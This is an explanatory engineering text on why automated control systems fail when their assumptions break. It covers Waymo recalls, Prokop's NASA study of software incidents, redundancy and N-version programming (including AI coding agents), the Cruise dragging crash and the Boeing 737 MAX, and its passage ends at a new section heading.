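Flooding caused another recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy for 3,791 cars, which was to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Limiting where and when the cars drive makes the assumption that the road ahead is passable true more often, but it relies on predicting where the water will be. SFist (2026) reported that two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

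Roadworks proved even harder to handle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

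California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall that followed apparently covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers notes, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents of that autumn. Several of the incidents were clustered on one day, probably because cars with the same software respond the same way to an unfamiliar layout of cones.

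These incidents show how often old assumptions fail in new surroundings. As Waymo expanded to 15 cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle", in the words of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The incidents do not measure Waymo's overall safety, and the company reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

### Which parts were rules and which were learned

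A robotaxi's software combines instructions written by engineers with components trained on data. Waymo's recall reports describe what its software does but do not specify which parts are written by engineers and which are trained. The company's published research uses neural networks to recognise objects and predict movement, so the parts that do this were probably trained.

| Incident | Probably fixed | Probably learned | What went wrong |
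|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Treat a dark light as a four-way stop; wait for an answer | Recognising a dark light | Too many cars waited for answers |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Avoid obstructing priority vehicles | Predicting what other road users intend | A changed prediction triggered the feature wrongly |
| Flooded road | Restrictions on where and when the car may drive | Detecting the water | The car slowed but did not stop |
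| Construction zones | Unclear | Recognising signs and cones | The car missed the zone, ranked other hazards above it, or both |

A car may rank one hazard above another because of either a written rule or a learned preference. The power cut is the clearest case of a fixed rule failing. On the flooded road, the car recognized the hazard but responded wrongly, and it is unclear from the recall report how the car chose its response.

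### Deliberate interference

People can also make an assumption false on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Attackers can jam a drone's satellite navigation or transmit false signals that give the drone the wrong position.

An attacker looks for whatever the system does not tolerate. The landing rule that requires three contact readings in a row protects well if false readings are random and rarely last long, but an attacker who controls the switch will hold it closed.

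Plausibility filters have a similar weakness. The lander's filter rejects any altitude more than 500 metres from its prediction and moves its estimate halfway towards each reading it accepts. If an attacker increases the error in the readings by one metre every second, each reading stays within two metres of the prediction. After ten minutes, the estimate is wrong by about 600 metres and the filter has rejected no readings.

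Tests with random noise are unlikely to find such an attack. Engineers can instead ask specialists to attack the system before release, or check its readings against an independent source that the same attacker can't easily manipulate, such as air pressure for a drone's altitude.

### Why drift goes unnoticed

Each successful run looks like evidence for all of a system's assumptions, but it is evidence only for those that could have caused a failure in that run. Let A be the assumption that the horizontal bias will stay within its limit on Ariane 5. Ariane 4 could not reach the limit, so its flights were equally likely to succeed whether A was true or false. By Bayes' rule,

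P(A | success) = P(A) × P(success | A) / P(success) = P(A).

Even a hundred successful Ariane 4 flights should not have made an engineer any more or less sure of A. The inquiry board saw a "definite risk" in treating the unit as validated by its earlier use.

Engineers have good reason to leave working software alone, because changing it can introduce new errors, as it did with the Patriot's clock and Waymo's school-bus feature. But when they reuse it, they still have to check its assumptions against the new conditions. Ariane 5's engineers could have compared the expected horizontal bias with the software's limit before the first flight.

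Drift also goes unnoticed when nobody measures it. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the data revealed the shift in the range gate. Army officials considered the Israeli experience unusual because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They could have tested this assumption by asking battery crews how long their systems had been running.

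## Why some control failures cannot be undone

A reboot could have cleared the Patriot battery's clock error before the Scud reached Dhahran, but once the missile was too close to intercept, no software fix could help the soldiers in the barracks. Many control failures have a similar deadline for correction, which can pass before anything has visibly gone wrong.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains all states from which some available command can still bring the system back to safety. The point of no return is the moment the system leaves this set.

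The numerical model of an unstable machine shows where the set ends. With its original values the model is

x′ = 2x + u

where x is the deviation and u is the command, again limited to 1 unit in either direction. If x is positive, the strongest correction is u = −1, which gives x′ = 2x − 1. The deviation shrinks only if this is negative, so x has to be below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, full correction holds the deviation where it is. Above 0.5 the deviation grows whatever the controller commands. The same holds on the negative side, so the machine is recoverable only while x is below 0.5 in size.

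The boundary depends on the machine's instability and the actuator's strength, not on the gain, so drift can move it but a better control law cannot. If control power falls by 40 per cent, the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the law with a gain of 4 is still within its stability margin and still corrects small deviations.

Mathematicians have studied such sets since 1976 in a field called viability theory. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, describe it as the study of how systems can keep within constraints. The field's central concept is the viability kernel. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, define the kernel as the set of starting states from which at least one possible course of the system stays inside a given region.

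Suppose the machine in the model breaks when x reaches 1 or −1. The permitted region runs from −1 to 1, but the viability kernel runs only from −0.5 to 0.5. A machine at 0.7 is still intact, but it will break 0.46 seconds later even with full correction. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) treats a ban on entering failed states as insufficient because a controller can obey it at every step and still reach a state from which failure is unavoidable.

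*Inevitable collision states* defines a similar concept in robotics. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has no room to swerve. It needs 25 metres to stop, so if an obstacle appears 24 metres ahead, the car will hit it two seconds later even if it brakes fully at once. Braking is still worthwhile, because the car then hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second instead of 20, with a twenty-fifth of the energy. A controller should therefore keep acting to limit the damage after a collision becomes inevitable.

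A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air to avoid a collision. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) treats a drone as safe if it can follow at least one path of unlimited length without a collision. In a valley, for example, the drone could circle with enough clearance.

Robots rarely know about every obstacle. In a talk on robots with a limited field of view, Fraichard and Bouraine of INRIA, a French research institute, said that nobody can guarantee in general that such a robot will never collide with anything. They settled for a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision is inevitable. This guarantee is useful for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft.

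For most real machines, engineers have to calculate the kernel numerically, on a grid of sample states. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states that a finite grid can produce a kernel that includes unsafe states, and presents a method that keeps the estimate conservative at any grid resolution. The result still depends on the model of the machine. If an engineer calculated a boundary of 0.5 and control power then fell by 40 per cent, the engineer would still treat a machine at 0.4 as safe when it could no longer be recovered.

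### Wrong commands and silence

Suppose the controller fails when the deviation is 0.05, a tenth of the way to the boundary. If it stops sending commands and the actuator returns to neutral, u is zero and the deviation grows as

x = 0.05 · e<sup>2t</sup>.

It reaches 0.5 when e<sup>2t</sup> = 10, so

t = ½ · ln 10 ≈ 1.15 seconds.

If the controller instead commands full force in the wrong direction, u is +1 and x′ = 2x + 1. The solution that starts at 0.05 is

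x = 0.55 · e<sup>2t</sup> − 0.5.

It reaches 0.5 when e<sup>2t</sup> = 1/0.55, so

t = ½ · ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.30 seconds.

Silence leaves almost four times as long for a crew or a backup system to act.

| Deviation when the controller fails | Time to the boundary with no command | Time with full command in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.35 s |
| 0.01 | 1.96 s | 0.34 s |
| 0.05 | 1.15 s | 0.30 s |
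| 0.2 | 0.46 s | 0.18 s |
| 0.4 | 0.11 s | 0.05 s |

Keeping the machine close to its desired state protects it well if the controller stops sending commands, but very little if the controller sends wrong ones. Reducing the deviation from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 0.8 seconds before the machine leaves its recoverable set when commands stop, but only 0.04 seconds when they are wrong. Wrong commands can drive the machine out of this set even from perfect balance.

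The size of the difference depends on the machine. If the model were stable, with x′ = −2x + u, deviations would shrink toward zero after the controller stopped sending commands, and full force in the wrong direction could never push x past 0.5 if it started below that value. An actuator also doesn't always return to neutral when the computer stops sending commands, since a valve or control surface may stay where the last command left it.

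Control software that stops sending commands is dangerous in any machine that needs constant thrust to stay up or slow down. The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April 2019 after a software error made its computer reboot repeatedly, which shut down the engine during the descent. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) lists this crash among 47 incidents in which automation misbehaved.

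### What makes a failure permanent

For machines that fly, the deadline usually depends on momentum and height. Suppose the delivery drone's motors stop at 20 metres and can produce thrust of twice its weight once restarted. The drone can then slow down as quickly as gravity speeds it up, so it needs as much height to stop as it has already fallen. Its point of no return is at 10 metres, 1.4 seconds after the motors stop. If the motors take half a second to return to full thrust, the restart command has to come within about 0.9 seconds. These figures assume that the drone stays level and that there is no air resistance.

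Fuel also limits recovery, because a machine in flight or in space can seldom refuel. The Hakuto-R lander ran out of fuel while its altitude estimate was wrong, and correcting the estimate after that could not have saved it. In 1994 a mistaken thruster firing used up the propellant of Clementine, an American spacecraft that had been studying the Moon, and left it spinning at about 80 revolutions per minute. Clementine achieved two of its three main objectives but never made its planned visit to an asteroid. According to Prokop, it had launched before its software was complete or tested.

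NASA's DART spacecraft, built to demonstrate an automatic rendezvous, gradually ran out of propellant in 2005. Its navigation software reset repeatedly because the spacecraft's measured and estimated positions disagreed. The software gave too much weight to the estimate, so the two positions never converged. Meanwhile, the guidance software kept using propellant to correct the course. Detecting the error sooner would have saved propellant for another attempt.

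Sometimes a command could still save the machine, but the controller cannot compute it because it no longer has the machine's correct orientation. Ariane 5 lost this information when both of its inertial units shut down. The Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi lost it in 2016, when its software calculated the wrong orientation from its gyroscopes after a star tracker (a camera that finds a spacecraft's orientation from the stars) failed. Hitomi's thrusters then fired in the wrong direction and increased its spin. The fail-safe used the same wrong orientation, and an incorrect command from the ground, meant to start a safe mode, made the spacecraft spin even faster. This corresponds to the case in the numerical model where force is applied in the wrong direction. The recoverable set calculated from the physics is therefore too large, because the calculation assumes that the controller has correct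 information about its state.

Loss of power and loss of contact can reinforce each other. NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million spacecraft, launched on 26 February 2025 to map water on the Moon, and its signal stopped abruptly the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes the spacecraft as cold and low on power, with its solar panels pointing away from the Sun and no attitude control, meaning it could not turn itself. NPR (2026), which obtained the review board's findings through a Freedom of Information request, reported that software had pointed the panels 180 degrees from the Sun. A flat panel facing that way collects no sunlight, whereas one tilted 60 degrees from the Sun still collects half as much as one facing it directly.

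Lunar Trailblazer's misdirected solar panels let its batteries run down, according to JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends*. The spacecraft then had no power to turn its panels towards the Sun, which was the only way to recharge. Engineers could not recover it because, without two-way contact, they could not fully diagnose the fault or fire the thrusters, NASA explained. The agency kept listening for a signal until 6 July 2025.

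The pointing error alone might not have ended the mission. The review panel also blamed "many erroneous on-board fault management actions", and Gizmodo's *The Stupidest Glitch Imaginable Killed a $72 Million Lunar Mission* quotes the panel's view that any single anomaly "could have been recoverable given enough time". Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* adds that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had not properly tested the pointing software before launch. A ground test with a simulated Sun should easily reveal a 180-degree error.

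A spacecraft that loses power can sometimes be recovered. Controllers lost contact with the joint ESA-NASA Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) on 25 June 1998, during planned calibrations and manoeuvres. ESA (1998) reported that a joint investigation board found no fault on the spacecraft and blamed errors on the ground for the loss of orientation. NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) describes code changes that nobody had properly reviewed or approved. The team had simulated each change separately but never all of them together. They had also set one gyroscope's fault detection wrong by a factor of twenty.

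Whether a spacecraft can recover from a loss of power can depend on its orbit as much as on its software. When SOHO lost power, it was probably spinning slowly, with too little sunlight on its panels to generate electricity. A spinning spacecraft keeps its axis pointing in nearly the same direction in space, so over a year-long orbit around the Sun, the angle of the sunlight changes by about one degree a day. ESA engineers therefore expected the sunlight on SOHO's panels to increase each day. By 3 December SOHO was pointing at the Sun again with all its instruments on, though it had no spare roll gyroscope left, according to the SOHO Re-Certification Board's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998).

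Injury to people is permanent even when the machine is undamaged and easy to restart. Treatment-planning software from Multidata Systems miscalculated radiation doses after unexpected input, for example when users drew the treatment area counterclockwise. Prokop counts 15 deaths in the resulting accidents. A recoverable set calculated for the radiation machine alone would not have shown this harm. The calculation has to include the dose the patient has already received, because no later command can reverse it.

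### Prokop's study of 55 incidents

Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, has tried to find out how often software fails by giving wrong output and how often by giving none. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* expands the collection from 47 incidents to 55, dating from 1962 to 2023. Spacecraft account for 31 of them, rockets and aircraft for eight each, and missiles for two. The other six involve medical devices and commercial systems.

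Two NASA teams spent two years compiling the collection from mission archives, accident reports, books, journals and websites. They included cases in which automation acted unexpectedly or failed to act, and this led to the loss or near loss of lives, a mission, time or money, even if the software was not the root cause. The teams then answered a set of questions about each incident.

| Finding | Incidents | Share |
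|---|---|---|
| The software gave wrong output | 47 of 55 | 85% |
| The software fell silent or lagged badly | 8 of 55 | 15% |
| A reboot would have cleared the wrong output | 1 of 47 | 2% |
| A reboot would have ended the silence | 3 of 8 | 37% |
| Extra code could have prevented the incident | 22 of 55 | 40% |
| Nobody could reasonably have known ("unknown-unknowns") | 9 of 55 | 16% |

A reboot seldom corrects wrong output because the program restarts with the same code and assumptions. The one exception was the Patriot's clock error. Even a reboot that clears the fault may come too late; in the numerical model, it would have to finish within 0.30 seconds.

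A computer that sends wrong commands is also harder to detect than one that goes silent. A watchdog timer reacts when a computer stops sending regular signals, but not when the computer sends wrong commands on schedule.

Prokop traces 58 per cent of the incidents to the program's code and logic, 16 per cent to stored data, 15 per cent to unexpected sensor input and 11 per cent to commands from operators. An error in stored data made the Gemini 5 capsule land 130 kilometres short in 1965. A programmer had entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees in 24 hours instead of 360.98. The Soviet Phobos 1 mission ended in 1988 after a technician left a hyphen out of an operator command. The command switched off the thrusters that kept the spacecraft facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down.

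Only ten of the 55 incidents came from traditional programming mistakes, such as timing errors between parallel processes. None came from a faulty compiler, operating system or programming language. The 22 cases of missing code fit the qualification problem better, since the programmers had often not foreseen the situation that arose.

Most of the outcomes were severe. Seven incidents (13 per cent) killed people and one caused only injuries. Another 19 (35 per cent) resulted in the loss of the vehicle or the mission, and eight (15 per cent) ended a mission early. Twelve were close calls, and eight caused delays or loss of service. The listed death tolls add up to 403, of which 346 come from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which Prokop counts as one incident.

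The incidents include too few silent flight systems to test the lesson of the numerical model, although the raw counts agree with it. Of the 47 incidents with wrong output, 33 killed people, destroyed a vehicle or ended a mission, compared with one of the eight with silent software. But four of those eight systems were a power grid's monitoring software, two internet services and an aviation notice database, none of which had a vehicle to lose. The other four were flight systems, of which only Beresheet was lost.

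### How far the figures can be trusted

The teams chose incidents by their consequences. In slides on the study, Prokop (2024) defines a "significant" failure as one that caused death, injury, the loss or end of a mission, or a significant close call. Crashes that a reboot fixes without harm are therefore excluded, so the sample overstates the share of software failures that involve wrong output and understates how well reboots work.

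A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose flight software stops producing output 1,000 times, and a reboot clears 990 of these failures harmlessly, but the other ten cause serious incidents. Suppose it also produces wrong output 60 times, and 50 of these failures cause serious incidents. Wrong output would then account for 50 of the 60 cases (83 per cent) in a collection of serious incidents, but only 60 of all 1,060 failures (6 per cent).

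The 85 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that failing software will give wrong output. But a designer who wants to prevent disasters needs to know what they have in common, and a collection of serious cases suits that purpose. Forty-seven of them are ample evidence that a watchdog timer and a reboot are not enough.

Several answers are also matters of judgement, as Prokop acknowledges. The published paper counts the 2003 North American blackout and the 2021 Facebook outage as fixable by a reboot, but the slides do not. With the slides' answers, a reboot would have helped in one of the eight silent cases instead of three.

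The figure for missing code is probably too low. Prokop asks whether adding code could have averted the incident and answers "no" for Ariane 5, although the inquiry board thought that protecting one more variable, which would have taken extra code, would probably have saved the flight. The answer for the Mars Polar Lander, where one added line corrected the fault, is "yes". With hindsight, a few added lines could have prevented almost any of these incidents, so the question does not separate the cases well.

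The "unknown-unknowns" are more doubtful still. They include the Delta III, although a stability analysis that included the 4-hertz vibration predicted the failure. Another is a Tupolev Tu-204 of the Russian airline Red Wings, which crashed after landing in December 2012, killing five of the eight crew members. Its thrust reversers could deploy only if both main landing gears were compressed, and the right one was not. The Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw 19 years earlier had a similar rule, so the Tupolev's designers and operator had a published precedent. Removing these two cases would lower the share from 16 to 13 per cent.

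The share of incidents counted as unknowable also depends on which incidents the teams happened to add. In Prokop's 2023 version it was 20 per cent, with the same nine incidents out of 47. None of the eight incidents added later counted as unknowable, so the percentage fell even though no incident had been reclassified. One of the eight was SOHO, which is listed as a lost mission under its launch year, 1995, although it was recovered in 1998.

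The study covers fifty-five serious incidents in six decades but has no count of successful operations. Without the number of flights or operating hours, nobody can use the collection to calculate a failure rate, compare one kind of controller with another, or tell whether software is becoming safer. Prokop expects errors in stored data to become more important as engineers reuse the same code with different settings, but labels this speculation.

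## Why redundancy, fail-safe rules and human takeover can fail too

A reboot would have cleared the wrong output in only one of Prokop's 47 incidents of that kind, so designers add other protections. They install spare units that can outvote a faulty one, program an emergency action that is supposed to be safe, or keep a person ready to take over. All of these have prevented accidents, but they rest on assumptions that can be false when the protection is needed.

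### Redundancy and common-mode failure

Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers that vote on every command, and each computer goes wrong on one flight in 1,000. The vote fails only if at least two of them go wrong on the same flight. If their failures are independent, the probability is about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

or one flight in 333,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each computer's failures have a cause that affects every computer, such as a mistake in a shared design. That cause alone defeats the vote on 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of flights, or one in 20,000.

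| Arrangement | All failures independent | 5 per cent of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three computers, majority vote | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Five computers, majority vote | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 |

In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent units at once. Where such a cause exists, adding more units barely improves reliability.

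It is reasonable to assume that parts that wear out will fail independently, but the NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this assumption does not automatically hold for software. Ariane 5's two identical inertial units, for example, shut down together. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, describe a similar failure at NATS, which runs British air traffic control. A latent fault shut down the main flight server, then the standby server, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

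### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Copies of one program share its mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams instead write the program separately from the same specification, on the assumption that they will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

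Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results in 99 per cent of the cases. To test for independence, let P₀ be the probability that no program fails on a given case and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' individual failure rates. If the failures are independent, the expected number of cases on which two or more programs fail together is

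1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁).

This comes to 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Separating the programmers did not prevent them from making the same mistakes, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at JPL, shared several faults with other programs.

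### The debate over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment, saying that the programmers were students, the problem was small and the development process was casual. In their own study, six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

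In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares programs' outputs, not their faults, and that quite different faults had made programs in their experiment fail on the same inputs. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested whether programs fail independently, and noted that its 64-page specification prescribed much of the design. The NASA-led study provided better evidence, and its results also contradicted independence. Its 20 programs came from four universities, and one of the critics was on the team.

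The critics were right that short student programs are a poor stand-in for an airliner's software, and Knight and Leveson had said their result applied only to the problem they used. But nobody had shown that a more rigorous development process would make failures independent.

Voting did reduce failures in the experiment. Knight and Leveson report an average of about 700 failures per million cases for a single program and 40 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure counts imply that the vote would have failed about once per million cases. Voting therefore made failures some 17 times rarer, but they were still nearly 40 times as common as independence would predict. This gap matters most when the required failure rate is very low. US regulators interpret "extremely improbable" for an airliner's critical systems as no more than one failure in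 a billion hours, and a designer who reaches that figure by multiplying small probabilities is assuming the independence that the experiment did not find.

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 test by giving its specification to AI coding agents, and accepted 48 of their programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. When two of the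 three programs shared the common error, the vote could still fail 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among LLM-generated programs, using 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain expected from independence.

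Redundancy can also help detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ for too long. This fail-safe action works without identifying which program is right, because the crew can fly and land without the system.

### Fail-safe rules and the Cruise collision

A fail-safe rule sets what a machine does when something has gone wrong and there is no time for a full diagnosis. A robotaxi usually stops, preferably at the side of the road, which the industry calls reaching a "minimal risk condition". A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision or, like Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, block an ambulance. The rule works only if pulling over reduces the danger.

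On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan driven by a human hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what followed in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
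| −0.78 s | She lands about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest |

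The software chose its response according to where on the car the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before. The lidars used for this tracking detected almost nothing of the woman except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore ordered a stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

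The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find a better one. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car wrongly detected a side impact and correctly followed its fail-safe rule for one. Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA covered 950 vehicles.

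Whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman is disputed. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to command braking as soon as she landed, and thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car had several earlier warnings, because it tracked her as she stopped in the Nissan's path. There is no such dispute about the dragging. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

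The earlier calculation for landing rules also applies here. If dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. No car could be that certain after hitting a person and losing track of them. Koopman would have required at least a remote worker's approval before the car moved again. Such approvals created a queue for Waymo when hundreds of cars met dark traffic lights, but collisions with pedestrians are probably too rare to cause one.

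A rule to stay put would also fail in some situations, for example on a railway crossing or next to a burning vehicle. A designer can make the harmful action harder to trigger than the harmless one, and add a rule that doesn't depend on the same diagnosis. Cruise had such a rule, a check on wheel rotation. It only had to detect that a wheel was not turning like the others, whether or not the software had recognised the woman, and it ended a manoeuvre that might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

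### Human takeover and the Boeing 737 MAX

A human operator, such as the remote pilot of an automatic drone, can deal with situations that nobody programmed for, but only if the operator notices the problem, understands it and acts while recovery is still possible.

Boeing relied on pilots in this way when it designed the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) for the 737 MAX. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, the software lowered the nose by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. One activation could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch if the sensor reading was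 still high.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was reading about 21 degrees too high. After take-off from Jakarta, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing's procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. After the power was later restored, MCAS activated again and the aircraft crashed.

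The NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had assumed they would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and correct it with the control column, the trim switch and, if necessary, the runaway stabiliser procedure. To check this, its test pilots flew a simulator in which the stabiliser moved by itself, but the simulation did not include the sensor failure that would cause the movement.

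In the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered warnings that the airspeeds and altitudes shown to the two pilots disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these problems was real while pulling against the nose-down force. They did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for the effect of multiple alerts.

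Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. But a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the time people need

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem with human takeover in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people with the parts they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then needs more skill than usual because the situation is abnormal, but has had less practice because the machine normally does the work.

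Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An operator who has not been controlling the process also needs time to find out what state it is in. The better the automation, the less often operators have to intervene, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. Bainbridge suggested regular practice, either in a simulator or by letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift.

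Attentive drivers who are already steering take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night, according to Exponent's review for the Cruise investigation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a simulator take back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel between 60 and 800 metres. The situations were not urgent, so people would need less time in an emergency, but a designer has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones.

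In the numerical model of an unstable machine, a full command in the wrong direction leaves at most 0.35 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. No person, however well trained, could take over in that time. The Cruise car's remote staff connected to its video within five seconds of the impact, which is fast for humans, but the car had started dragging the woman three seconds before they connected.

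### When the backups work

Some machines are stable without their computers, so people have enough time to take over. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. Its momentum and mechanical controls kept it flying, and the pilot did not notice.

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. Aircraft with this software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without a similar event. The crew quickly applied full manual braking and stopped the aircraft about 9 metres before the end of the runway.

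The three computers shared a fault, so having three gave no protection against it, but the manual brakes still worked without them. The pilots were also well placed to take over because they were already concentrating on the landing, they could feel that the aircraft was not slowing down, and the right response was the same whatever the cause. The 737 MAX crews, by contrast, had to diagnose a fault before they could choose a response.

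On 28 October 2018, the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from a third pilot, who was in the cockpit as a passenger, the crew switched off the stabiliser motor, trimmed the aircraft by hand and completed the flight to Jakarta. They reported the airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but not that they had switched off the motor, so the pilots who flew the aircraft the next morning did not know how the previous crew had kept control.

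## Whether controllers that adapt or learn are less brittle

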